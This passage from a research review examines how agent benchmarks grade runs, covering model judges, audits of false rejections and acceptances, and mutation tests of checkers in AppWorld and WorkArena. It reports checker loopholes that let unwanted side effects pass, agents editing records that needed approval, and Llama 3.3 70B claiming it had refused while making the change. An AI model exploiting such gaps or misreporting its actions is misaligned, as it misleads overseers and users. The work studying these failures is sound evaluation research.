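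The criteria also need care. Yang and colleagues treat sorting by price as a crucial step, but an agent could also find the cheapest mouse by reading every price. A judge that required the sort button would repeat the mistake of action matching. A better criterion would require evidence that the mouse was the cheapest, however the agent found it.

### Written guidelines for commercial apps

Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidDaily*, set 350 tasks in 94 closed-source apps for things like transport, shopping and social media. Agents run on real phones. The judge, called GRADE, receives a written guideline for each task with three tiers:

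- **Operational obligations** are the things the agent must do, whatever route it takes.
- **Output quality** covers what the agent produces, such as a summary or a recommendation.
- **Negative constraints** are things the agent must not do, such as making a payment when the user only asked to preview it.

The third tier brings GRADE closer to a goal-level check, though it covers only the unwanted actions that the guideline's author foresaw.

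GRADE first goes through the run step by step and takes notes, so that a price visible on only one screen isn't lost. It then compares the notes with each tier. Rules settle any conflict, and an unresolved obstacle can lead to a fail even if the agent seems to have met its other obligations.

Sui and colleagues tested GRADE on 879 runs that people had labelled over three rounds of review. GRADE matched the labels on 87.37% of the runs. A judge that failed every run would have matched 75.8%, because people passed only 213. GRADE passed 188 of those 213 runs, a recall of 88.3%. It also passed 86 runs that people had failed, so nearly a third of its 274 passes were wrong (68.6% precision).

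On this sample, GRADE would report a success rate of 31.2%, compared with 24.2% based on human judgments. The published scores, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 62.0%, may also be too high, by an amount that will depend on the agent. GRADE's false acceptances also depend heavily on the judge model, rising from 86 to 279 when GPT-4o replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

Guidelines also helped people. Five non-experts judged 100 visually ambiguous runs, and their verdicts matched the expert labels 49% to 60% of the time without guidelines and 56% to 67% with them, compared with 73% for GRADE. A quick human opinion is therefore not a reliable standard on hard cases, and a benchmark needs careful reviewers to test its judge.

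### Judges on the web

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Earlier results were hard to trust. Reported success rates on WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, were near 90% for some agents, but a simple agent that did little more than search Google could complete 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. WebVoyager's judge also reads the agent's final answer, and those answers sometimes contained false claims.

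The new judge, WebJudge, lists the key points of the task, rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and decides from the key points, the most relevant screenshots and the actions. It doesn't read the answer. At least two people labelled each of the six agents' runs, and a third resolved disagreements. Using the model o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. Its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

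Because WebJudge ignores the agent's answer, it is unlikely to detect errors in it. For example, if a user asks how long a drive takes, an agent can open the right page and then report the wrong time.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks and had an expert label each one. A second person labelled some of the runs and agreed with the expert on 89.3% of those. None of the 12 model judges tested reached 70% precision. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy some cereal, but the agent stopped after adding it to the basket. A judge passed the run and described the cereal as purchased.

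The judges were much worse at finding side effects. Lù and colleagues asked several versions of a GPT-4o mini judge whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could cause side effects. Experts agreed with only about 7% of the flags, so a benchmark that relied on this judge to find side effects would get mostly false alarms.

Lù and colleagues also compared the benchmarks' own rule-based checkers with the experts. The checkers had higher precision than the judges, at 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%, so they failed nearly half of the runs that experts considered successful. Both kinds of scorer could also rank agents incorrectly. On WebArena tasks, experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, but the checkers and a GPT-4o judge each put Qwen2.5-VL slightly ahead.

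### Stricter tests in 2026

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the most demanding judge so far, the Universal Verifier, which was built for web tasks. The verifier writes its criteria from the instruction alone, before it reads the run, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. For each criterion, it finds the most relevant screenshots. It scores the run twice, once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, to expose claims that the screens don't support. A separate pass checks for side effects. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. One run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

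Rosset and colleagues report that the Universal Verifier rarely passed runs that people had failed. It passed 1% of such runs in a set of 140 labelled by in-house experts, and 8% in a set of 106 labelled by outside annotators. But only about one in six of those 106 runs had succeeded, so even a small error rate on the failures made many of its passes wrong. The published figures imply that roughly 60% of the runs it passed in that set had succeeded. In both sets, it also failed nearly a third of the runs that people had passed.

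The outside annotators labelled each run before and after seeing the judge's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 outcome labels (16.6%), 31 of them from pass to fail. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Some changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had accepted an agent's pick as the cheapest used Porsche that met the user's conditions, although a cheaper one was visible in the results. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, so 0.39 is the fairer measure of agreement, even if the second set of labels is more accurate.

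WebJudge did much worse here than in its own paper. It was right on 64% of the same 106 runs and passed 40% of the failed ones. The runs came from a different agent. Rosset and colleagues also count an unsupported claim in the answer as a failure, and WebJudge isn't designed to catch such claims.

*Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), by contrast, reports that people who hadn't seen a judge's verdicts on WebVoyager tasks agreed with 94.2% and 92.1% of them in two samples of 50 runs. A judge's accuracy on one set of runs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, especially if the definition of success has changed.

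Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test for phones, using 931 labelled runs collected from six benchmarks. They combined six judging methods with five models, and the resulting 30 judges were correct on 76.4% to 90.9% of the runs. The most accurate was their own simple judge, using Gemini 3 Flash. This seems to conflict with Rosset and colleagues' finding that careful design matters more than a newer model. One possible reason is that many of the Universal Verifier's extra steps check for false claims in an agent's answer, whereas phone tasks often require the agent to change something on the device.

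The models also tended to err in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were false rejections, while with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were false acceptances. A benchmark that changes its judge model can therefore report a different success rate for the same runs.

The table gives precision and recall for the main judges, with the web benchmarks' checkers for comparison. The Universal Verifier's precision figures are estimates based on its published error rates.

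| Scorer | Runs | Human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge with Gemini 3 Flash (Wang and colleagues) | 931 | 2–4 people per run | 87.6% | 96.3% |
| SPA-Bench's model stage with GPT-5-mini (Wang and colleagues) | 931 | 2–4 people per run | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| A3's essential states with GPT-5-mini (Wang and colleagues) | 931 | 2–4 people per run | 92.3% | 63.8% |
| GRADE (Sui and colleagues) | 879 | Three rounds of review | 68.6% | 88.3% |
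| Most precise of the 12 web judges (Lù and colleagues) | 1,302 | Expert review | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini (Xue and colleagues) | 1,302 | Expert review | 82.0% | Not given |
| Universal Verifier, in-house set (Rosset and colleagues) | 140 | In-house experts | About 99% | 68% |
| Universal Verifier, outside set (Rosset and colleagues) | 106 | At least 2 people per run | About 60% | 69% |
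| Web benchmarks' checkers (Lù and colleagues) | 1,302 | Expert review | 83.8% | 55.9% |

Precision isn't directly comparable between sets of runs, because it falls when fewer runs succeed. GRADE's precision is much lower than the simple phone judge's, but they passed similar shares of the failed runs in their own sets, about 13% for GRADE and 15% for the simple judge. Their precision differs because 53% of the phone runs had succeeded, compared with 24% of GRADE's.

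Agreement between a model judge and people tends to look higher when people check single criteria instead of whole runs. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone tasks, reports 95.7% agreement on individual criteria over 100 runs. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 on 518 checkpoints in desktop tasks, with most errors caused by windows that hid the evidence. The judge in OSWorld-Pro also assesses parts of a run, matching each step to a subgoal. These agreement figures don't show how often the final verdict is right, since one misjudged criterion can change it.

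### Internal state or a judge?

The DigiWorld paper argues for reading an app's internal state because judges are biased and can be misled. There is good evidence that they can be misled. In one run described by Lù and colleagues, the agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, from Wang and colleagues, the agent typed a note with the right name and text but never saved it. Judges passed the run because the note was on the screen, but a checker would have found no file. On the AndroidWorld runs in their set, the benchmark's checker was right 94.6% of the time, while three versions of the simple judge were right between 88.8% and 92.2% of the time.

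There is weaker evidence for another bias, that a judge might favour agents built on its own family of models. GRADE's judge uses Gemini 3 Pro in a benchmark where Gemini models took the top two places, but they may simply be the best agents. Xue and colleagues expect less bias when a judge mainly reads screenshots, which no model wrote. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports a small test on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, in which a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from the agent's own family did.

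Sui and colleagues argue for model judges because commercial apps don't expose their internal state, so a benchmark that depends on that state is limited to a handful of utility apps. This seems right, but commercial apps also change constantly, so Sui and colleagues describe their success rates as a snapshot.

A benchmark that reads internal state will fail some good runs its author didn't foresee, and it can't test many everyday tasks. A benchmark that uses a judge can cover those tasks, but it will pass some failed runs because they look right. The judge's scoring also varies somewhat. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times on the same runs, the success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points.

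Which errors do more harm depends on how the judge is used. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's F1 predicted well whether its ranking of agents matched the human ranking, while precision alone did not predict this at all. This may be because a strict judge can still reject some agents' good work more often than others'.

For training, false acceptances may matter more, because they reward the agent for failing. Wang and colleagues trained a small agent on AndroidWorld's easy tasks, and it reached a success rate of 54.6% when the checker supplied the reward and between 39.9% and 45.4% when the judges did. The checker also did the final scoring, which favoured the agent trained with it. Of two equally accurate judges, the one with higher precision produced an agent that scored 2.7 points higher. That lead disappeared on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so the evidence that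 higher precision helps is only suggestive.

Some newer judges operate the device themselves to collect more evidence. In one run that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent added songs to a music queue but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed whether the songs were there. A judge with access to the phone could open the queue and check. This would work in many commercial apps too, as long as the judge doesn't change anything while checking.

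## How often do scorers reject work that met the goal?

Benchmark developers publish a success rate but rarely report how many of their fail verdicts were wrong. In their July 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues measured this for 150 runs scored as failures on five web and desktop benchmarks.

### An audit of 150 fail verdicts

The audit used runs that other researchers had already published. Ninety-three came from AgentRewardBench, the collection of web runs described above, and covered four benchmarks. The other 57 came from three agents' attempts at OSWorld-Verified. The audit sampled evenly across agents and, on OSWorld, across kinds of app. Every run had a fail verdict, so the audit could find false rejections but not false acceptances.

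Each run received one of four labels:

- genuine failure, if the agent didn't do the task and a person would also have failed it
- false rejection, if the outcome satisfied the task but the checker failed it
- broken task, if the request was impossible, the expected answer was out of date, or the environment blocked the agent
- unclear, if the record didn't contain enough evidence to decide

GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently labelled all 150 runs, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They gave the same label to 92.7% of the runs, but often disagreed about why an agent had failed. Dong and colleagues sent human reviewers all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the label or the reason for failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. Two groups of reviewers labelled these 104 runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Where the two groups agreed,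 their label was final, and a majority vote decided the rest. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had given.

The last column of the table counts false rejections and broken tasks together.

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong fail verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
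| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The rates for single benchmarks are less certain. The same method gives intervals of about 10% to 29% for OSWorld and 0% to 14% for WorkArena, where the observed rate was zero.

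These intervals don't account for differences between annotators. On the 104 runs that both models and both groups of people labelled, Claude Sonnet labelled 7.7% of the fail verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each labelled 13.5% as wrong, and the other group 20.2%. Those runs include every case on which the models disagreed, so the spread is probably wider than it would be for the whole sample. Still, different annotators could have moved the overall rate by a few points.

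### Why good runs failed

All five false rejections on WebArena came from matching the text of an answer. One was the request for book recommendations described earlier.

OSWorld's checkers rejected valid alternative solutions. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in business software, and a request to fill in a given field has few correct alternatives. That probably explains why its checkers rejected no work that met the goal, though they could still have passed work that didn't.

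Broken tasks differ from wrongly rejected work because the user didn't get what they wanted. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to report the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery information. In an AssistantBench task about places to eat, one search engine returned an error, and then Google showed the agent a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. A fail verdict accurately describes the outcome in both cases, but the agent wasn't at fault.

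These errors are much harder to find when a benchmark publishes only text logs, without screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. The number of false rejections they found fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude Sonnet.

### What wrong fails do to a score

If *s* is an agent's success rate and *r* is the share of its fail verdicts that are wrong, turning those fails into passes gives:

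corrected score = s + r × (1 − s)

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so it fails 16.5% of the tasks. If 17.5% of those failures were scored wrongly, correcting them would add about 2.9 points (0.175 × 16.5) and raise the score to 86.4%. With 361 tasks, that is about ten of the agent's sixty failures.

This calculation slightly overstates the score because it counts broken tasks as passes. False rejections alone made up 14.0% of the audited OSWorld fails, and correcting only those would add 2.3 points. Broken tasks should probably also be removed from the total, which would bring the score to 86.3%.

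A correction of this size may not change a ranking. If 17.5% of the fail verdicts were wrong for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, the 2.6-point gap between them on Yutori's leaderboard would shrink by about half a point.

Error rates aren't always so even. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to use the sites. People then reviewed every run scored as a fail. They changed a verdict only if the answer or the recorded state of the site supported the change, and they didn't accept the agent's own notes as proof.

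The reviewers found between 9 and 14 false rejections in each setting, and correcting them raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 points. Without the guidance, the checker had passed 49 runs under the 15-action limit and 43 under the 25-action limit, so the extra actions appeared to do harm. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. Under the 15-action limit, the checker had passed 49 runs both with and without the guidance, but the corrected totals were 61 and 58. The uncorrected scores would have misled a developer about the effects of both the guidance and the extra actions. The corrected differences are small, and each setting had only one run per task, so they don't establish whether either one helped.

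The false-rejection rate also depends on the denominator. In Gan and colleagues' setting with the most errors, the checker wrongly rejected 14 runs, which were 11.5% of its 122 fails but 24.6% of the 57 successful runs. The earlier finding that web checkers failed nearly half of all successful runs is a share of successful runs, so it isn't comparable with Dong and colleagues' 15.3%, which is a share of fails.

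### Why the rate may not transfer

The calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 uses an error rate from other agents, which may not carry over. On WebArena tasks, 21.7% of the failing scores that Dong and colleagues audited were wrong, whereas the share for GPT-5.5 was between 8% and 11%. The 21.7% figure comes from only 23 runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The share of recorded failures that are wrong could well be higher for a stronger agent, because it has fewer genuine failures while the number of faulty checkers stays the same. Suppose 20 of OSWorld's 361 tasks have a checker that rejects correct work, and two agents both do those 20 tasks correctly. If the weaker agent is marked as failing 200 tasks, 10% of those failures are wrong. If the stronger one is marked as failing 60, a third are wrong, and correcting them would add 5.5 percentage points to its score. In practice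 the weaker agent would also get some of those 20 tasks wrong, which would make the difference between the two rates larger.

The benchmark's maintainers keep correcting tasks, and developers who test on it for months may learn what its checkers accept. Both could make wrongful rejections less common. Reviewing all sixty or so failed runs of one leading agent would settle the question directly, and that is fewer runs than the 2026 audit covered.

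The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), which tests a judge that picks the best of several runs at the same task. In 35 OSWorld tasks, the benchmark's checker failed the run that the judge picked but passed another. The researchers reviewed those 35 picks and accepted 23, and the paper attributes the disagreement to checkers that recognise only one solution. They may have been lenient because they were reviewing their own system's choices, but leniency seems unlikely to explain all 23.

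### Repairing OSWorld

Some of OSWorld's early errors came from changes to real websites, which had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the benchmark's Chrome section, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). The paper reports that this lowered the score of an agent called UI-TARS by 28 percentage points in that section. Since 13 out of 46 is 28%, the figure holds only if the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task, and it is better read as an upper limit.

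XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 in response to about 300 problems of this and other kinds. The lab had already spent hundreds of hours on maintenance, and the repair took about ten people roughly two more months. It concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

Several of the problems were false rejections that would have been hard to foresee:

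- One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. There is an empty line between them, and an agent could reasonably change its spacing or leave it alone.
- Another asks the agent to join two data files without specifying what to do with the second header row.
- A third asks for a custom background in VS Code. The task's author had marked this as impossible, so the only way to pass was to give up, but agents found an extension that did it.

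The team mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone. Some tasks now accept any of several answers. Other checkers allow a range of colours or ignore a dollar sign in a spreadsheet cell. For some web tasks, the checker now reads the page's address instead of its layout, which sites change more often. The team also replaced some sites that block automated visitors and extended booking periods so that reservations would remain available.

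When an instruction was too vague to use as written, the team added details such as an exact file name or format. These details make the scoring fairer, but they also make the request sound less like one from a user.

Some failures had nothing to do with the checker. In one task, the set-up program sent keystrokes to move the cursor to the ninth line of a document before the agent started. If the word processor was still loading, the keystrokes had no effect and the agent started in the wrong place. The repaired set-up waits for the document to open.

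Much of the feedback came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, and it was useful because they run the benchmark often and see its faults. But a company has more reason to report a task that wrongly fails its agent than one that wrongly passes it, so the repairs may have removed more false rejections than false acceptances. XLANG Lab complains that many people report nothing and instead correct their private copies, so their scores can't be compared.

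### What remained after the repair

Epoch AI reviewed the repaired benchmark when the best agents scored almost 70% on it. One reviewer read all 361 tasks, and a second checked a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate they consider normal for an AI benchmark.

Some of these errors would fail any agent that did the work properly. In one task, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. In another, the user wants to see rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires the pickup and return times to be noon, which the user never mentioned. Other errors make the checker too lenient. When a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, the checker tests only that the agent has zoomed out, so an unreadable 10% zoom would pass.

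If all of these errors made a pass impossible, no agent could score much above 90%. The best framework on Yutori's list scores 90.2%. A score this close to the limit is plausible because lenient checkers make passing easier and the maintainers may have fixed other tasks since the review. It suggests that little of the remaining gap to 100% is due to agents' limitations.

False rejections are harder to count when an instruction is ambiguous, because whether the fail verdict was wrong becomes a matter of judgment. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on each of three slides. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to a group. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the task was hopelessly unclear, while the other guessed the intended meaning.

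The benchmark also keeps changing. About 10% of the tasks depend on live web data, and in the months after July 2025 the maintainers edited about 10% of the instructions. An agent's score can therefore rise because someone fixed a task. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts could replace much of the intended clicking in another 30%. An agent that uses a terminal or scripts may produce an unusual but valid result of the kind a narrow checker rejects.

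### Repairing WebArena

WebArena's errors came more from how it compared answers. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, clarified vague instructions and replaced the text matching. On the one agent tested, these changes reduced false rejections by about 11%.

In WebArena-Verified, the agent now returns its answer as structured data, with separate fields for the kind of work it did, whether it succeeded, and what it found. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a request for monthly order counts. The agent replies with a mixture of "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the checker converts them all to full month names, so the answer matches. The scoring doesn't use a model as a judge.

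For tasks that change something on a site, the checker reads a log of the requests the browser sent to the server. Redesigning a page doesn't break this check. The log also lets researchers rescore an old run after correcting a checker.

In another repaired task, an agent gave an incomplete answer, which the documentation treats as a formatting problem. The task, described in ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, asked for the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls, and the agent gave a long address for Buffalo's airport only. The new version asks for just the name, state and postcode, but its example of a correct answer lists two airports, so the agent's answer should have failed in any format.

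Structured answers can also cause false rejections if an agent finds the right information but doesn't follow the required format. ServiceNow expects this to be rare with modern models. Gan and colleagues, who used a different format, attributed 9 of the 102 failures in their best setting to commands the software couldn't execute.

Other teams have made their own corrections. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports a 67.4% success rate on WebArena after fixing 71 tasks and changing how the benchmark judges answers. Two published WebArena scores may therefore have been scored by different standards, and a fair comparison would require rescoring both agents' runs by the same one.

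## When do scorers accept work the user would not?

Dong and colleagues' audit covered only fail verdicts. To find undeserved passes, someone has to check the passes against a clear definition of a correct run. In a correct run, the agent makes the change the user requested and leaves everything else as it was. Software engineers call these two requirements the postcondition and the frame condition. For the text to Jane, the postcondition is that she received the message, and the frame condition rules out duplicates and other changes.

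The frame condition is harder to check than the postcondition, but postcondition checks can also fail badly. Audits have found benchmarks that an agent can pass without doing the tasks. Users will usually notice when a request had no effect, but an extra change alongside finished work is easier for both users and checkers to overlook.

### How AppWorld and WorkArena look for extra changes

In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, such as a payment app and a music player, by calling functions instead of using a screen. One task is to send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid their share of a work dinner. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a version in which three coworkers owe money, so a correct run sends three requests.

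AppWorld's tests examine how the run changed the database. For the dinner task, they check the agent's answer, which tables changed, and whether each new request matches what its receiver owes. They also cover much of the frame condition by checking that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing request. But none of the tests counts the new requests.

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) sets 33 kinds of task in the business software ServiceNow. In five of them, the agent fills in a form with up to 26 fields to create a record, such as a report of an IT incident. The checker finds the new record in the database and compares the requested fields with the expected values. In their audit, Dong and colleagues found no cases where WorkArena's checkers wrongly rejected an agent's work.

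The checker relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to record fields the task doesn't name, rather than comparing those fields directly. If the agent changes one, the script sets a flag, and the checker gives no credit if it finds the flag. However, the script stores the flag in the page, so the flag is lost when the agent submits the form and a new page loads.

### Planting mistakes in correct runs

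Abrich tested both checkers with a method from software engineering called mutation testing, in which a tester deliberately breaks a program to see whether its tests notice. Here the correct run takes the place of the program:

1. Run the benchmark's own reference solution and confirm that it passes.
2. Change one thing, such as leaving out the last action, altering a value or repeating the last action.
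3. Carry out the edited run from a fresh start, using only actions that an agent could take.
4. Inspect the resulting data with a separate program.
5. Let the benchmark's unmodified checker grade the run.

The separate inspection matters because repeating an action sometimes has no effect. For example, liking a song twice added nothing to the database. Abrich counted a pass as a confirmed false acceptance only if the inspection found the unwanted change.

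Abrich repeated the last write (the last action that changes stored data) in 48 AppWorld tasks, three versions of each of 16 templates. AppWorld's tests passed 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of these, the repeat added nothing that the inspection could count. The other six were confirmed false acceptances, from all three versions of two templates, the work dinner and a request to add songs to a queue.

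In the dinner task, one coworker gets two requests for the same share and may well pay both. The tests don't detect this because they store each new request by receiver, so the duplicate replaces the original. The song-queue tests compare the songs as a set, so a repeated song counts once.

Repeating the last write changed the data in 15 AppWorld tasks, from five templates. The tests rejected nine of those runs, including ones with a duplicate text message or a duplicate payment. AppWorld's guide for task writers recommends counting new records, so the two templates whose tests accepted the repeated write look like oversights rather than a sign of generally lax tests.

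In each of 36 runs on WorkArena, Abrich filled in one field that the task hadn't mentioned and then submitted the form. When the checker ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs, which covered 12 fields on two forms. One of the fields was the group assigned to do the work, so an unrequested value there could send a job to the wrong team. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result because serial numbers changed on one form and some fields were hidden or locked.

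WorkArena's software normally runs the checker after every step the agent takes, which catches more. In Abrich's tests of this setup, the checker caught the extra field in all 12 runs where the agent filled it first. When the agent filled it last, the checker caught it in all four cases where it was a drop-down menu, but missed it in all eight where it was a text box or a link to another record.

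Abrich thinks timing is the likely cause. A browser reports a change to a drop-down menu as soon as someone picks an option, but reports a change to a text box only when the cursor leaves it. If the agent fills in the text box last, the cursor leaves it only when the agent clicks to submit the form, and the flag is lost with the page. Two agents could therefore save identical records but get different verdicts because they filled in the fields in different orders.

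Both checkers did much better on missing or incorrect work. Abrich planted omissions and wrong values in 261 runs, and the checkers rejected 252. In the other nine, the field Abrich skipped already held the right value by default, so the record was correct. The checkers also rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with a different amount or recipient. Every confirmed false acceptance in the study involved a side effect.

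### Counting fixes one gap

Abrich repaired the dinner task by adding one test to a copy of AppWorld's checks. The test required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money. A similar test for the song queue required the queue to grow by the number of songs the user had asked for. The repaired checks rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

The added tests also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. But in one of those runs, the agent had added songs to the queue and also started playing music, which nobody had asked for. A test that counts songs can't detect that. Each added test catches only the kind of error its author noticed, and an agent can violate the frame condition, the requirement that nothing else change, in many other ways.

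Abrich changed a copy of WorkArena's checker to keep the flag outside the page. The changed copy rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

The study doesn't estimate how common such gaps are. Abrich read the checkers' source code and wrote the edits by hand, aiming them where a gap seemed likely. Different versions of one template almost always get the same verdict, so the six AppWorld cases are closer to two findings than six. The only side effect Abrich tried on AppWorld was a repeated action. Abrich runs a company that makes tools for checking automated actions, though the code and evidence are public.

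An August 2026 study by Sun, cited by Abrich, gives some independent support for the pattern. Sun altered the saved end states of correct runs on three benchmarks. The official checkers rejected 100 of the 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all changes outside the task.

### Side effects in unedited runs

A gap in a checker distorts scores only if agents make the mistake the checker misses. AppWorld's published test runs from 2024 include 249 in which an agent created a payment request. In 29 of them, the agent sent the same request twice, and in at least six of those the database ended up with a duplicate. An agent might repeat a request when it can't tell whether the first attempt went through. All 29 runs failed, nine of them on a test that counted the requests, so none earned an undeserved pass. But none of these runs used the two faulty templates.

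Stronger evidence comes from business software. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tests nine models on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulation of a company's IT and customer-service systems. Agents in this simulation use software tools instead of a screen. Khurdi's program compares the whole database before and after each run. It reports damage if the agent made a change outside the task that can't be undone or that needed an approval the agent didn't have.

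One task involves an IT change that needs an advisory board's approval, and the agent should stop at that point. Three of the models did damage in 20 of their 80 runs on this task, and the benchmark's checker passed 18 of the 20. In those 18 runs, the agent left the status of the change alone but edited something else, such as its description, its implementation plan or a work note on an incident. The checker tests only the status of the change and whether an incident has been reopened, so it could not have detected these edits.

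Khurdi's definition of damage is strict. Some users wouldn't mind a reworded description, but most would object to an agent rewriting the plan for a change awaiting approval. The checker reads neither field, so it passes both edits. Khurdi wrote the tasks to provoke damage, and the 18 passes come from one task, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

The damage was also intermittent, and no task produced it on every run. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model Khurdi tested, did damage in 5 of its 32 runs on the approval task. At that rate, a benchmark that ran the task once would miss the damage 84% of the time, even with a perfect checker. It would need about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

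In 12 of its 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made a change that needed approval and also declared that it had refused. Khurdi argues that a judge would score these runs as safe refusals. A judge that read the agent's actions as well as its messages might notice the change, but in a recent test that Abrich cites, even the judge that was best at finding side effects identified only 24.1% of 232 cases.

### How lenient are official checkers?

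Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited the official scorers of six benchmarks by running solutions of known quality through them. They did this most thoroughly on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a bank. For each of 146 tasks, they built four kinds of test run:

- the reference solution, which should pass
- a run that does nothing, which should fail
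- near misses, with one step missing or one value slightly wrong, which should fail
- harmless variants, for example with an extra look-up, which should pass

The checker gave the right verdict on every test run for 89 tasks. For another 33, it accepted at least one near miss, and on average it caught only about half of a task's near misses. For the remaining 24, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so a run that does nothing passes the database comparison. The benchmark has no other test for 23 of those 24.

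*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) runs its checks before the agent starts as well as after it finishes, to detect tasks that would pass with no work done. But when the right outcome is to change nothing, the benchmark also has to check what the agent told the user.

The table shows the faults that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by running solutions through the scorers. It leaves out tasks whose reference solution failed in the researchers' own set-up.

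| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 tasks accept a near miss or can't detect that the agent did nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a software fix with a piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks get different verdicts on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
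| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a faulty output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 tasks accept a faulty output |

Apart from those in MCP-Atlas, which uses a model judge, most of the faults made scoring too lenient. In one Agents' Last Exam task, the agent has to assign transactions to customers, but the checker compares only totals, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer".

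This seems to contradict Lù and colleagues' finding that web checkers marked nearly half of successful runs as failures. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. Web tasks often ask for a written answer, which can have many acceptable wordings, while a database usually has fewer acceptable end states. The audit may also have missed some false rejections, because its harmless variants on τ²-bench were close to the reference solution and real agents find less predictable ones.

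The table also can't show how many of an agent's actual passes were undeserved, because a checker may accept a near miss that no agent ever produces. Abrich cites two reviews of real AppWorld passes. One found the evidence consistent with all 220 successes it examined, while the other changed 17 of 142 successes to failures. Neither review checked for changes outside the task.

### Comparing the whole state

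A benchmark can compare everything in its apps with the state that a correct run should leave, instead of adding a test for each side effect. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this with six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, which agents operate through the screen. Each app's full contents fit in a small text file. The agent earns 1 if the apps match the target state and 0 otherwise.

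Ullrich and colleagues contrast full-state comparison with two common ways of scoring. Rewarding an agent for imitating a person's actions penalises other valid routes. Checking for only one change, such as the purchase of the right flight, misses anything else the agent did, such as sending the user's card details to a stranger. Comparing the full state allows any route and catches any extra change within the apps. It would have caught the duplicate payment request and the unrequested music.

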